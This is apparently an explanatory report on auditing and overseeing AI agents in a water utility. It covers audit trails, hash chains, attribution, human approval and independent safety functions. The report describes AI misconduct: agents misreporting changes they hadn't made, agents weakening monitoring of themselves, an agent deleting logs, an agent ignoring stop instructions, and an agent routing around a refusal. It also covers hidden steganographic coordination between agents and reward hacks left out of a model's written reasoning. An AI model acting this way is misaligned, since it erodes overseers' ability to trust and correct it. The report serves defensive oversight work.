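A utility can have plenty of logs but no audit trail, for instance if anyone with the right password can edit them. Even a sound audit trail may not explain an incident, because it may record that the control agent sent "1,700 rpm" but not why it chose that number. An explanation doesn't settle attribution either. If the control agent acted because the planning agent asked it to, the investigator still has to find out why the planning agent asked.

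For the pump, the investigator needs to learn:

1. what the pump did, according to an instrument that doesn't depend on the agents
2. which command changed the speed, and whether an agent, an operator or someone with a laptop sent it
3. on whose authority the sender acted
4. why the gateway let the command through
5. what the control agent had read, and where the figure of 1,700 came from
6. what else was happening in the plant, such as a low tank or another pump out of service
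7. in what order the messages, the command and the change of speed occurred
8. whether an operator had any warning before the vibration switch tripped.

A pump may run too fast for several reasons. A contractor may have set the wrong scale in the drive, the electronics that control the motor's speed, so that a correct command for 1,450 rpm produced 1,700. Someone may have changed the speed by hand, or an attacker may have planted the 1,700 figure in a document. Good records let an investigator rule out most of these causes within a day.

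### What each record needs

The questions lead to a set of fields. For the command that reached the pump, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What the investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Record number, and the record that led to it | 48,213, following 48,209 | Which message prompted the command |
| Agent and model version | Control agent, software 3.2, with the model's exact version and settings | Which system acted, and what to rerun |
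| Delegating person | Duty operator, grant of 22:00, through the planning agent | On whose authority the agent acted |
| Inputs | The full text the model read, or a reference to it | Where the figure of 1,700 came from |
| Tool call | Set speed, pump two, 1,700 rpm | Exactly what the agent requested |
| Permission decision | Allowed, range 600 to 1,750 rpm, rule version 12 | Which rule let the command through |
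| Plant state | Tank one at 3.6 metres, pump three out of service | Whether the command made sense at that moment |
| Synchronised time | 02:14:07, clock error below 0.1 seconds | Where the command falls in the sequence |
| Result | Drive accepted the command; measured speed 1,702 rpm at 02:14:31 | Whether the command took effect |

CISA and ASD's ACSC ask for less, suggesting that owners log timestamps, inputs and outputs in their example of a model that recommends maintenance. An agent that moves equipment also needs log fields for authority, permission and result. The agencies also ask owners to log an AI system under an identity distinct from any user or machine, which prevents the confusion that arises when an agent acts through a borrowed account.

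Timestamps can put events in the wrong order. If the gateway's clock runs four seconds behind the planning agent's computer, the log may show the command going out before the request for it. SCADA software that polls a PLC once a minute may also register the higher speed up to a minute late. All the machines should take their time from one source. Each record should also name the record that led to it, so that the sequence doesn't depend on clocks alone.

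Those links work best if all the agents' messages go into one place. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend a unified audit log of every exchange between agents, and human-readable records of tool use. The investigator can then follow record 48,213 back to 48,209, and from there to the contractor's report, without having to match entries from four separate logs by hand.

The gateway and the software that runs the agents should write these records, not the language model, because Joo and Kim's agents often reported changes they hadn't made. The records should also include refused commands, since an investigator would see an incident differently after learning that the agent had requested 1,900 rpm and been refused just before it requested 1,700.

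### How a hash chain exposes an edit

Suppose the engineer who set the gateway's upper limit at 1,750 rpm wants to hide the mistake, and changes the logged command from 1,700 to 1,450. A hash chain makes such an edit detectable. A hash function H turns any data into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. With a good function, even a tiny change to the data gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find other data with the same one. In a hash chain, each record's hash also covers the hash before it:

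h(i) = H(h(i−1), record(i))

As a toy example, let H(a, b) be the remainder when 31a + b is divided by 997, let h(0) = 1, and let the records be three successive speed commands.

| Record | Command | Stored hash | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,400 | 434 | 434 |
| 2 | 1,700, edited to 1,450 | 199 | 946 |
| 3 | 1,450 | 640 | 866 |

If the engineer edits only the command, anyone who recomputes hash 2 gets 946, which doesn't match the stored 199. If the engineer also overwrites 199 with 946, hash 3 recomputes as 866, which doesn't match the stored 640. To hide the edit, the engineer has to replace every hash from record 2 to the end of the chain.

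(The toy function is useless for security. A command of 2,697 rpm would give the same hash as 1,700. A real function such as SHA-256 has no known shortcut of that kind.)

A computer can replace every hash in seconds, so the chain protects the log only if somebody else holds a later hash. If the utility sent 640 to its regulator at 02:20, the rewritten chain will end in 866, and the regulator will notice the mismatch when they compare hashes. The gateway could send its latest hash outside every minute using very little bandwidth, since a SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long. It can send the hash over a one-way link, as CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend for data that moves from OT to business networks, so the copying doesn't open a path back into the plant.

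### What the chain doesn't catch

A hash chain can expose later edits to any record, but a record that was false when the gateway wrote it still has a valid hash. If the drive's speed sensor reads 1,450 rpm when the true speed is 1,700, the chain preserves the wrong number. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point out that neither hash-chained logs nor signed sensor readings confirm that the data were true at their origin.

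The chain also doesn't reveal omissions. A command from a laptop plugged in behind the gateway is never recorded, so it leaves no gap in the numbering. To detect it, the investigator needs a second source, such as a power meter on the pump. If the meter shows a jump in power with no matching command in the chain, the chain is incomplete.

Someone could also delete the end of the chain. If the engineer removes every record after 02:13, the remaining records still verify. A hash that the regulator received at 02:20 reveals the deletion, but records written after the last hash was sent out have no such protection. The gateway should also write an entry every minute when nothing is happening, because otherwise a missing end looks the same as a period without activity.

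A genuine record can cover less than its reader assumes. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) cites measurements by a company that monitors public web addresses. The company found 74 readings that had stopped at exactly its tool's limit of 8,388,608 bytes. The hash of such a reading is correct but covers only the beginning of the page. The paper proposes that every important record state whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from and what it left out. At the utility, this would expose a nightly export that silently stops at 10,000 rows.

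### Keeping agents away from the log

An agent that can edit logs can erase evidence of its own mistakes, and an attacker can also use the agent to erase evidence. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise owners to run agents in isolated environments with no write access to logs. They also recommend that the system hold any request to delete a log until a person has reviewed it. That rule would have stopped the patching agent that deleted firewall logs for an insider.

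Letting agents add entries is also risky, because a manipulated agent could add misleading records, or so many that the disk fills up and the system overwrites the oldest ones. The gateway should therefore record agents' actions, instead of the agents themselves, under an account that no agent can use.

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the company's monitoring of them.

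Even a safe log can have gaps, because a tool may run outside the area the owner monitors. If the planning agent sends readings to a contractor's online service, the utility can record what it sent and what came back, but not what the service did with the readings. The agencies recommend that the owner use several independent monitoring systems and check their findings against each other and against the agents' reports.

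### Too much text, too little from the equipment

Agents produce far more text than anyone will read, but storing it is fairly cheap for a utility. If an agent takes 500 actions a day and each comes with 200 kilobytes of text, roughly a hundred pages, it produces 50,000 pages a day. That is 100 megabytes a day, or about 37 gigabytes a year, which fits on a memory stick.

In 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated a hack in which a swarm of agents took part. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and a message board with about 1.2 million file fragments. METR spent roughly $400,000 using AI to read these records, and its investigators still had doubts about whether the AI had told them the truth about what the other agents had done.

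A utility with four agents will have far fewer records to store, and it can reduce the problem further by keeping two sets. The short structured record of each command, like the one in the table, is small enough to keep for years and search with ordinary software. The full text of what each model read can be stored separately for a few months, with its hash in the short record to prove that nobody has changed it. The utility should keep the full text long enough for slow damage to appear, since a bearing may fail well after the incident that damaged it.

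Schroeder de Witt and colleagues discuss a much more detailed record, the provenance graph, which maps how every program, file and message on a network depends on the others. Investigators can query such a graph to trace an attack, but the storage it requires can be "debilitating" even for a single system. Nobody has yet worked out how to use these graphs to detect malicious events when several AI agents interact.

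An old PLC, by contrast, may keep no record of who changed a value, and CISA and ASD's ACSC note that a lot of older equipment also lacks standard data formats. The utility can record commands at the gateway and add a cheap speed or power sensor beside each pump. The records will still have gaps, and it's better to list them before an incident happens.

### From a sequence of events to a cause

Suppose the audit trail is good enough to reconstruct what happened. The contractor wrote in a report that pump two had been "tested unloaded at 1,700 rpm", and the reader agent entered 1,700 in the form as the pump's maximum speed. The forecasting agent predicted heavy demand at six in the morning. The planning agent requested the fastest possible refill, the control agent sent 1,700 rpm, and the gateway allowed it because an engineer had widened the permitted range for a test last spring and never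 narrowed it back.

The order of these events doesn't prove that one caused another. The planning agent might have requested 1,700 rpm whatever was on the form. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues distinguish correlational methods, such as flagging unusual behaviour, from causal methods, which are used to work out what would have happened if one thing had been different.

An investigator can test this by rerunning the agent away from the plant. One rerun proves little because the same input can lead to different actions, so the investigator can run the planning agent 100 times with the original form and 100 times with the maximum speed corrected to 1,480. If the agent requests an excessive speed in 70 of the original runs and in none of the corrected ones, the wrong figure was very probably a cause. This only works if the utility kept the exact inputs and can still get the same model. A utility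 that rents its model should have the vendor agree to keep old versions available for a set period, or the test may become impossible within months.

Finding the causes doesn't settle who is responsible. In this incident, changing any one of five things would have prevented the overspeed: the reader agent's mistake, the forecast, the planning agent's request, the control agent's command or the gateway's wide range. The forecast was accurate and needed no correction. The Shapley value, from game theory, divides an outcome among participants according to how much each adds on average. Because all five contributions were necessary, it gives each a fifth of the blame, including the forecast, so it doesn't help the utility decide what to change.

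Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point out that such methods also assume that the participants cooperate and have known aims, so an agent that hides its part can make the results misleading. They add that attribution gets harder with every delegation and is impossible unless the agents have traceable identities.

The guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommends investigating incidents with CAST (Causal Analysis using System Theory), which looks for causes in the whole system instead of in one faulty part. In the pump incident, investigators would ask why nobody compared the form with the maker's rating, who should have narrowed the range after the test, and why the drive had no upper limit of its own. The answers lead to fixes that would also work if a different agent or a person made the same mistake.

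### Coordination that leaves no visible trace

Even a complete transcript may not reveal everything that agents communicated, because they could use steganography, which conceals a message inside innocent-looking content. For example, two agents could agree that "soon" means one thing and "shortly" another. According to Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, agents can coordinate through messages that nobody can distinguish from ordinary ones, even with access to every word.

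Paraphrasing every message to remove hidden channels worked poorly in one reported test. A team of software-writing agents completed 15 of 50 programming tasks when its messages were left unchanged, but only three or four when another model paraphrased them, and some hidden channels survived the paraphrasing.

Fixed forms work better in a plant because they leave an agent less room to hide information. But an agent that can choose any minute of the hour to start a pump can still convey nearly six bits with each start (log₂ 60 ≈ 5.9). The historian would record every start, and the investigator would see nothing odd.

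Most of this evidence comes from theory and laboratories. At a utility, an ordinary mistake like the one with pump two is far more likely than coordination between agents. The possibility of coordination is still a reason to limit what a group of agents can do together, because the limit works even when nobody detects the coordination.

### Whether written reasoning is evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. On the night of the incident, the control agent might have written, "Tank one must be full by 05:30, and the pump's maximum is 1,700 rpm." An investigator would want to treat this as the explanation.

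A model's written reasoning can look cleaner as its behaviour gets worse, which is a good reason for caution. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning. Google looked at "reward hacks", shortcuts that earn a good score without properly doing the task. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by the end. Terms related to such shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent, while signs of actual shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent.

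In a comparable run where training had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the pressure caused the change. The results show that a vendor's training choices can change how reliable the written reasoning is as evidence, and the utility probably wouldn't know. The figures come from one small run that led to none of Google's products, so they can't be used to estimate how often a utility's own agent leaves things out.

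Suppose an investigator thinks it equally likely that an agent did or didn't take a shortcut, and suppose the agent never mentions a shortcut it didn't take. If its reasoning mentions none, the probability that it took one falls from 50 to about 10 per cent at the starting rate (0.112 ÷ 1.112), but only to about 27 per cent at the final rate (0.364 ÷ 1.364). The lack of a mention is still some evidence that the agent took no shortcut, but that evidence is much weaker at the final rate.

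An admission is more useful because it gives the investigator something to check. The control agent's reasoning mentioned the pump's maximum, and the audit trail confirms that this figure was in its input. The investigator can then use the reruns to test whether the figure influenced the agent. If the reasoning had mentioned a number that was not in the input, the investigator would have had grounds to distrust the agent's account.

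A utility should therefore keep the written reasoning, but treat it as an account that may be wrong rather than as a measurement. It may also be becoming less useful. The UK's AI Security Institute has tracked the properties that make it possible to catch misbehaving agents, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many are weakening, some faster than expected. Other tools are meant to explain a model's decisions from the outside, but CISA and ASD's ACSC say it is an open question whether they would be adequate for OT.

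### Who should check the records

The engineer who set the wide range shouldn't lead the investigation into it. Auditors have long required independence of this kind, but they usually treat it as a yes-or-no matter of who pays and controls the auditor. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that this is too crude when AI agents do some of the auditing. They grade an audit from 0 to 3 on three aspects:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the audited agent | What tampering the evidence would reveal |
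|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its own operators | The same model, safeguards, tools and hosting | None, because the evidence is the agent's own report |
| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | Some tools, safeguards or hosting, with a different model version | Editing by the agent |
| 2 | A separate firm that the audited organisation pays | At most a cloud provider | Also later rewriting by the operator or the AI provider |
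| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with a right of access | No AI component | Also records that the provider invented before they entered the log |

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. If a regulator appoints the auditor (3), but the auditor uses the same model as the audited agent (0) and relies on the agent's own report (0), the audit gets a 0. If a vendor won't disclose which model it uses, the grade for shared components can't exceed 1. A named person, never an AI system, has to sign the conclusion.

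The column on shared components deals with the same problem as reviewing agents that have a common blind spot, and there is evidence for it. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study of nine AI judges from seven model families whose combined verdicts carried about as much information as two independent ones. The usual formula for n judges whose errors have a correlation of ρ is

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

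With nine judges and an effective number of two, the correlation between judges (ρ) is about 0.44. At that correlation, adding more judges can't raise the effective number above 1/ρ, or about 2.3.

For the pump, suppose an internal team uses an AI reviewer built on the same model as the planning agent, and reads ordinary logs that the AI provider controls. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that this team would find and report 5.9 per cent of the faults of the types it could see. They assume that 90 per cent of the reviewer's misses are shared with the planning agent, which leaves the reviewer catching 9.9 per cent, and that the team reports 60 per cent of what it finds. Nobody measured either number, and other plausible values give results from 2.0 to 15.7 per cent. The calculation also leaves out anything the human auditors find themselves.

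The comparisons are more useful than the exact percentages. In the model, an outside firm that uses the same AI model family as the audited agent catches 8.9 per cent of the hardest kind of fault. An internal team that uses different AI components, ordinary checking software and well-protected records catches 51.6 per cent. A utility with a small budget should probably change the reviewer's AI model and protect the records before it hires an outside firm. But an internal team might report far fewer than 60 per cent of the findings that embarrass management, which would weaken this advice.

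Combining the grades into one number can mislead. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest minimum grades of 3, 2 and 3 for safety-critical systems, but in their model that combination does slightly worse than the internal team, whose lowest grade is only 1. They acknowledge the problem and call the minimums placeholders. For now, the three grades are more useful as a list of questions than as a pass mark.

One of the best auditors for a plant is ordinary software that compares each command in the gateway's log with readings from a separate power meter. It shares no model with the agents, but it checks only what its programmer thought of. If it reads the meter through the same faulty connection as the agents, it will also repeat their error.

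### Records an attacker would like to read

A complete audit trail can also help someone attack the plant. It shows which commands the gateway accepts, what the limits are, when the tanks run low and which pumps are out of service. The recorded inputs may include network diagrams, which CISA and ASD's ACSC list among the engineering data that remain valuable to attackers for a long time. Measurements that look harmless can also reveal an organisation's activities; water use at a military base, for example, could indicate how many people are there. The agencies warn that gathering operational data in one place lets an attacker plan damage more precisely.

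It is better to restrict who can read the records than to record less, because the missing field tends to be the one the investigator needs. Passwords and keys are an exception and never belong in a log. The utility can encrypt the full trail, keep it on site, require two people to unlock it, and send only the hashes elsewhere.

To let the regulator check single records without seeing the rest, the utility arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree. Software hashes them in pairs, then repeats this with the results until one hash remains. The utility sends that last hash to the regulator each day. To prove later that the pump command was among a million records, the utility discloses the command and about 20 hashes (log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 20). The software must add a random number to a short record before hashing it, because otherwise an outsider could guess its content by trying every possible speed.

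Hashes stop the utility from changing a record, but it can still refuse to show it, so an outside auditor needs a right of access that both sides agree on before any incident. Secrecy also limits which tools the auditor may use. If the auditor pastes the trail into an outside AI service, the plant's data leave the site, and if the provider trains a model on them, traces may remain in that model long after the utility deletes the original. If investigators of pump two need AI to read the transcripts, they should run it on a machine inside the utility, even if that rules out the best available model.

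## Safety functions and decisions kept from agents

A vibration switch stopped pump two on the night it ran too fast, though too late to save the bearing. The switch did not need a message from an agent or permission from the gateway, so it would have stopped the pump even if an attacker had controlled all four agents.

A protective function is independent of the agents if it still works when all of them are wrong or hijacked. The gateway nearly meets this standard, but it shares a network with the agents, and that night it let the command through because of an old setting.

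### Keeping a tank from overflowing

Suppose tank one has walls 6.2 metres high, and an overflow would wash away the soil under its foundations. The PLC normally stops the pumps at a depth of 5.5 metres. A planted instruction leads the control agent to raise that set point to 7 metres, and the gateway wrongly allows it.

Ordinary process control can't help, because the PLC now compares the depth with 7 metres and keeps the pumps running.

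A safety instrumented system has its own depth sensor, its own controller and its own switch in the pumps' power supply. At 5.8 metres the controller opens the switch and the pumps stop. Its limit is part of its own program, so the agent's set point has no effect on it. (Engineers grade how dependable such a system must be in safety integrity levels.)

A hardwired limit works without software. At 5.9 metres the rising water lifts a float, which breaks the electrical circuit that keeps the pump motors running. A mechanical limit doesn't need electricity either. At 6 metres the water reaches a wide overflow pipe and drains to a pond, which stops the level rising further as long as the pipe can carry the full flow from all three pumps.

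These protect only against overfilling. A tank that runs dry during a fire needs other protection, because stopping the pumps would make things worse.

How independent the barriers are depends on what they share:

| Fault | PLC | Safety instrumented system | Float switch | Overflow pipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent sends a wrong set point | Fails | Works | Works | Works |
| The PLC's depth sensor reads too low | Fails | Fails if it uses the same sensor | Works | Works |
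| An attacker controls the SCADA network | Fails | May fail if it accepts commands from that network | Works | Works |
| An attacker controls the workstation that programs the PLC | Fails | May fail if engineers program it from the same workstation | Works | Works |
| The PLC's power switch for the pumps sticks closed | Fails | Works if it has its own switch | Fails if it relies on the PLC's switch | Works |

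Sharing one sensor between a programmable logic controller (PLC) and the safety system that backs it up saves money but greatly weakens the protection. Suppose the PLC fails to stop the pumps filling a tank once in 10 years, and the safety system fails one in every 100 times it is needed. If the failures are unrelated, the tank overflows once in 1,000 years. Now suppose both use the same sensor, and its false readings cause a fifth of the PLC's failures. Those readings also keep the safety system from acting, so the tank overflows about once in 48 years.

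Agents can also weaken a safety system without touching it, by making the plant depend on it more often. If bad set points cause the PLC to overfill the tank once a month, the same safety system, with its own sensor, will fail to stop an overflow about once in eight years. A utility should therefore treat every trip of the safety system as a failure of whatever caused the trip, even when nothing spills.

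### The Triton attack

The 2017 Triton attack showed that intruders can use a shared route to reach a safety system. *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026) lists it among the notable attacks on OT. Intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia reached a workstation that could program the plant's safety controllers, and from there installed malware that could rewrite the controllers' programs. Each controller had a physical key that could have blocked reprogramming, but somebody had left it in the position that allows changes.

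A mistake by the intruders apparently exposed them. Some controllers detected a mismatch between their duplicate processors and shut the process down, and investigators then found the malware. If the malware had worked as intended, the plant could have kept running with safety controllers that no longer protected it.

Triton did not involve an AI agent, but a programming assistant installed today on a computer that can program a safety controller could have the same access the intruders had. The utility should therefore keep agents off all such computers. An engineer should also keep the controller's key in the position that blocks changes, and an alarm should sound if anyone turns it.

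Some decisions about safety functions should stay with people altogether:

- changing the depth at which the safety system trips
- bypassing the system, for example during maintenance
- restarting the pumps after a trip
- dismissing a trip as a false alarm.

An agent can still read the safety system's status and draft a maintenance plan, provided that its connection can't carry a command back.

### What nine agencies advised in December 2025

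CISA, ASD's ACSC and seven partner agencies published guidance on AI in operational technology on 3 December 2025. The NSA (2025), one of the partners, summarised it as advice to add AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks. The guidance is not legally binding.

The agencies say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT), because a model can produce a plausible but false answer, which would give operators wrong information at a dangerous moment. They add that people remain responsible for functional safety.

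The guidance doesn't define "safety decision". The term could mean only the decision to trip a pump or close a valve in an emergency, or it could also include setting the chlorine dose, since a bad dose can injure people. The wider reading fits the agencies' reasoning better, because a false answer does as much harm before an emergency as during one.

The sentence also refers specifically to language models, not to all machine learning. Elsewhere, the guidance lists small pre-trained models inside controllers as a possible way to maintain a known safe state. Such a model can only choose among a few fixed outputs, and engineers can test it far more thoroughly than an agent that writes its own plan.

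**One-way data.** The agencies prefer that operators push data out of the control network, so that an AI system doesn't need standing access to the network. At the water utility, the historian could copy its readings to an office server every minute, and the agents would read them there. The firewall would reject any connection from the office side. A data diode enforces the one-way flow in hardware. It has a light transmitter on the plant side and only a receiver on the office side, so no signal can travel back.

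Because nothing comes back, the sender can't confirm that a reading arrived. If the transfer stalls, a planning agent may keep using a two-hour-old depth reading, so the software should reject old readings.

A purely one-way design also rules out an agent that controls equipment. An operator would have to enter each recommendation the utility accepts. If the utility wants a control agent, it needs an inbound route, which the gateway could open for a single approved task and then close. This is less safe than a diode but much safer than a connection left open all year.

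The agencies advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. Where AI does change control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors and changes in the plant's state to trigger human intervention. For example, the control agent might adjust pumps on its own while the level in tank one is between 4 and 5 metres. It would have to hand over to an operator if the level left that range, if two depth sensors disagreed by more than 10 centimetres, or if the fire service reported a large fire.

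Every process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual work. The agencies want owners to set performance and safety thresholds for switching back, and to cover AI failures in their emergency procedures, including how to bypass or replace the system. They also suggest keeping staff in practice by training them to check AI outputs against other sensors and their own observations.

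Two of these measures rely on people, who have to make good decisions at the intervention points and be able to run the plant after a fallback.

### Approving each action or supervising with power to stop

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) distinguishes confirming a step from interrupting, pausing or taking over an agent. The difference matters most when the operator does nothing, for example because they are on the telephone. The agent then waits if the action needs approval, but carries on if the operator is only supervising.

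Approval therefore suits actions that are hard to undo, such as a change to the chlorine dose. Supervision suits slow work, such as a three-hour refill, where an operator can notice and reverse a problem. Many arrangements combine the two with other checks. The 17 experienced software developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) also set limits beforehand, planned work with the agent and reviewed it afterwards.

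Operators must be able to stop an agent even when it ignores instructions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox anyway and did not stop when told to. A stop button at the utility should therefore block the agent's commands at the gateway, rather than send the agent a message asking it to stop.

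Time also limits how many approval requests an operator can check properly. An eight-hour shift has 480 minutes, so an operator who receives 200 requests has at most 2.4 minutes for each, with no time left for alarms, telephone calls or breaks. If a proper check takes five minutes because the operator has to look up a pump's rating and call the maintenance crew, the operator can check only 96 requests in a shift.

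### How well people approve

In recent experiments, people usually decided much faster than that, and often wrongly. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's office tasks. In one task, a user wanted to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices, but the agent copied the raw invoice rows into a file and asked to send it. The recipient was on the approved list and the file had an ordinary name, so nothing in the request itself looked wrong.

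Each volunteer made 12 decisions with one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Also the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
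| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information clearly helped. Rearranging it may have helped further, but with 20 people per screen, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

At the utility, the request "set pump two to 1,700 rpm" looks as routine as the one about the invoice file. A better screen would also show that the pump's rated speed is 1,480 rpm and that the higher figure came from a test without load. Approval would still be a weak barrier if operators performed like the volunteers with the best screen, who let through about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

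None of the experiments here tested plant operators. Operators might do better, because they know their plant and are accountable for the result. They might also do worse, because half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which keeps people alert, whereas an operator may see one unsafe request in a month.

In Yan's experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading bank transactions, went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action allowed 96 of 238 such requests, or 40 per cent, and spent about eight seconds on each decision. The share falls to 32 per cent without one of the seven, a harmless call to an airport that most people allowed.

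Another group could write rules in advance, such as "never delete anything", but still let 60 per cent of the excessive actions through. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Participants in every group reported feeling in control.

A supervisor's confidence is a poor guide to whether oversight works. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people supervise a coding agent. The participants readily noticed faults that made a test fail, but they often missed faults with no visible sign and remained highly confident. A wrong pump speed produces no error message either, so ordinary software should compare each request with the equipment's ratings and show any mismatch in red before anyone approves the request.

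Human approval can also fail because users tire of prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents working with users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the users had switched on automatic approval, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. The sample includes only reports of trouble, so it can't be used to estimate how often approval fails.

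The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants corrected fewer of an AI system's errors when correcting them took extra work. If approving a command takes one click and refusing it requires a written explanation, operators will probably approve too many commands.

A long run of approvals doesn't prove that an agent has earned more freedom. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish. It also reports that after one developer refused several requests, the agent carried on another way. If an operator refuses to let an agent start pump three, the gateway should also block other ways of getting the same result until the operator lifts the refusal.

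People may also trust AI advice too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and members of the public on an identification task with AI advice. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted wrong advice. Distrust can cause harm too, for example if an operator refuses a correct proposal to close a valve on a burst main.

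The difference may arise because the people in that experiment gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, whereas someone approving an agent's request starts from the agent's answer. For a few important decisions, the utility could ask the operator to enter the pump speed they think is right before showing them the agent's figure. This would take too long for 200 requests but could work for ten.

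*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends that software first refuse any forbidden action and then allow any low-risk one, judging risk by how reversible the action is and how much damage it could do. Only the remaining requests go to a person. If the utility's rules settle 190 of the 200 requests, the operator has up to 48 minutes for each of the other ten.

Software can also catch some of what people miss. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that traced where each file came from, and it detected 89.2 per cent of 120 violations. When it could block actions, it cut the share of one agent's unsafe actions that went ahead from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent. The monitor and the volunteers faced different tests, so their results aren't directly comparable, but they support using human approval to back up fixed rules rather than replace them.

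### Whether the plant can run without the agent

Stopping an agent helps only if something else can take over. The utility could fall back on the PLC, which ran the pumps before the agents were installed. A PLC keeps its last set points, so if an agent raised the stop level to 7 metres before an operator disconnected it, the PLC will keep using 7 metres. The fallback procedure therefore has to disconnect the agent and restore a stored set of approved values.

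If intruders reach the SCADA server, operators may have to shut it down as well as the agent and send people to the pumping station. A 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training company, asked 696 practitioners about running safely without central control software. The 15 per cent mentioned earlier said they could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that another 34 per cent said they were partially capable, while 40 per cent did not know.

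Senior security executives were far more confident. Every executive who answered a separate survey expected production to continue if attackers fully compromised the company's office IT. But Hinton (2026) notes in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* that the two surveys asked different questions, and that SANS doesn't say how many executives replied. A plant might well survive losing its office network but not its SCADA software.

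Even a 48-hour test may be too short. Hinton reports that 31 per cent of ransomware incidents in the survey disabled a facility or system for eight to 30 days, and another 11 per cent for one to three months. These percentages are probably based on a few dozen incidents. Seven security vendors sponsored the survey, and some of them sell tools for monitoring industrial networks.

The "don't know" answers may be the most useful result, because a utility can do something about them. Only 29 per cent of respondents said their organisations test their resilience plans at least once a year, and 16 per cent said theirs had never formally done so. The executives said that plant managers and frontline staff, who would have to run the equipment, are required to attend only 58 per cent of exercises. Jason Christopher, who wrote the report, says an assumption does not count as a capability if it hasn't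 been tested.

In a 2023 SANS Institute survey, 56 per cent of respondents said they had a documented and exercised plan for reduced or manual operation during an incident. The later figure of 15 per cent measures the ability to run safely for more than two days, which is much harder than having a plan, so the gap between the two figures is not evidence of a steep decline.

The utility could switch its agents off for one day a month to check whether the PLC's stored values still suit the town's demand. It could also run without SCADA for a few hours once a year to check whether the staff on duty can do the work without a particular colleague. In the 2026 survey, 68 per cent of respondents said that losing one or two key people would delay their response or put it at severe risk.

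### An agent that reboots a live process

Fallback is hardest when the agent's job is to interrupt the plant. Le and Stadler, at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, trained an agent to respond to intruders in a software replica of a small industrial network with three supervisory computers, two PLCs and two water tanks. The agent learned by trial and error in a simulation where every outcome carried a penalty, and it isn't a language model.

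Every 30 seconds the agent receives six counts of network traffic. It uses them to estimate how far an intruder has got, and then does one of four things:

- nothing
- reset one supervisory computer
- reset the control process of one tank
- reset everything.

A reset reboots the machine, replaces its passwords and changes its network address, which should remove an intruder. It can also interrupt the process.

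The best version of the agent, working from six traffic counts, did nearly as well as one that could see the intruder directly. That is a good result, but Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, points out that the agent's estimates rely on a model of how the attacker behaves. Le and Stadler didn't test whether the agent would work on other networks or against other kinds of attack.

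A bigger problem for a real plant is what the agent counts as a cost. A tank process that an intruder has tampered with costs 10 points in every 30-second period, while resetting it costs 3. A simple rule that Le and Stadler use for comparison resets the process when the expected cost of tampering exceeds the cost of a reset. If p is the probability of tampering, that means

10p > 3, or p > 0.3

At that threshold, seven in ten resets would interrupt a process that nobody had tampered with. The trained agent uses a more complicated strategy, but it learned from the same penalties.

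The penalty for a reset is also always 3, whether the tank is full on a quiet night or nearly empty during a fire. Resetting everything carries a penalty of 12, only slightly more than the penalty for 30 seconds of tampering with one tank. Le and Stadler say their work doesn't yet consider operational safety, and they plan to add safety constraints and try the method on an industrial testbed.

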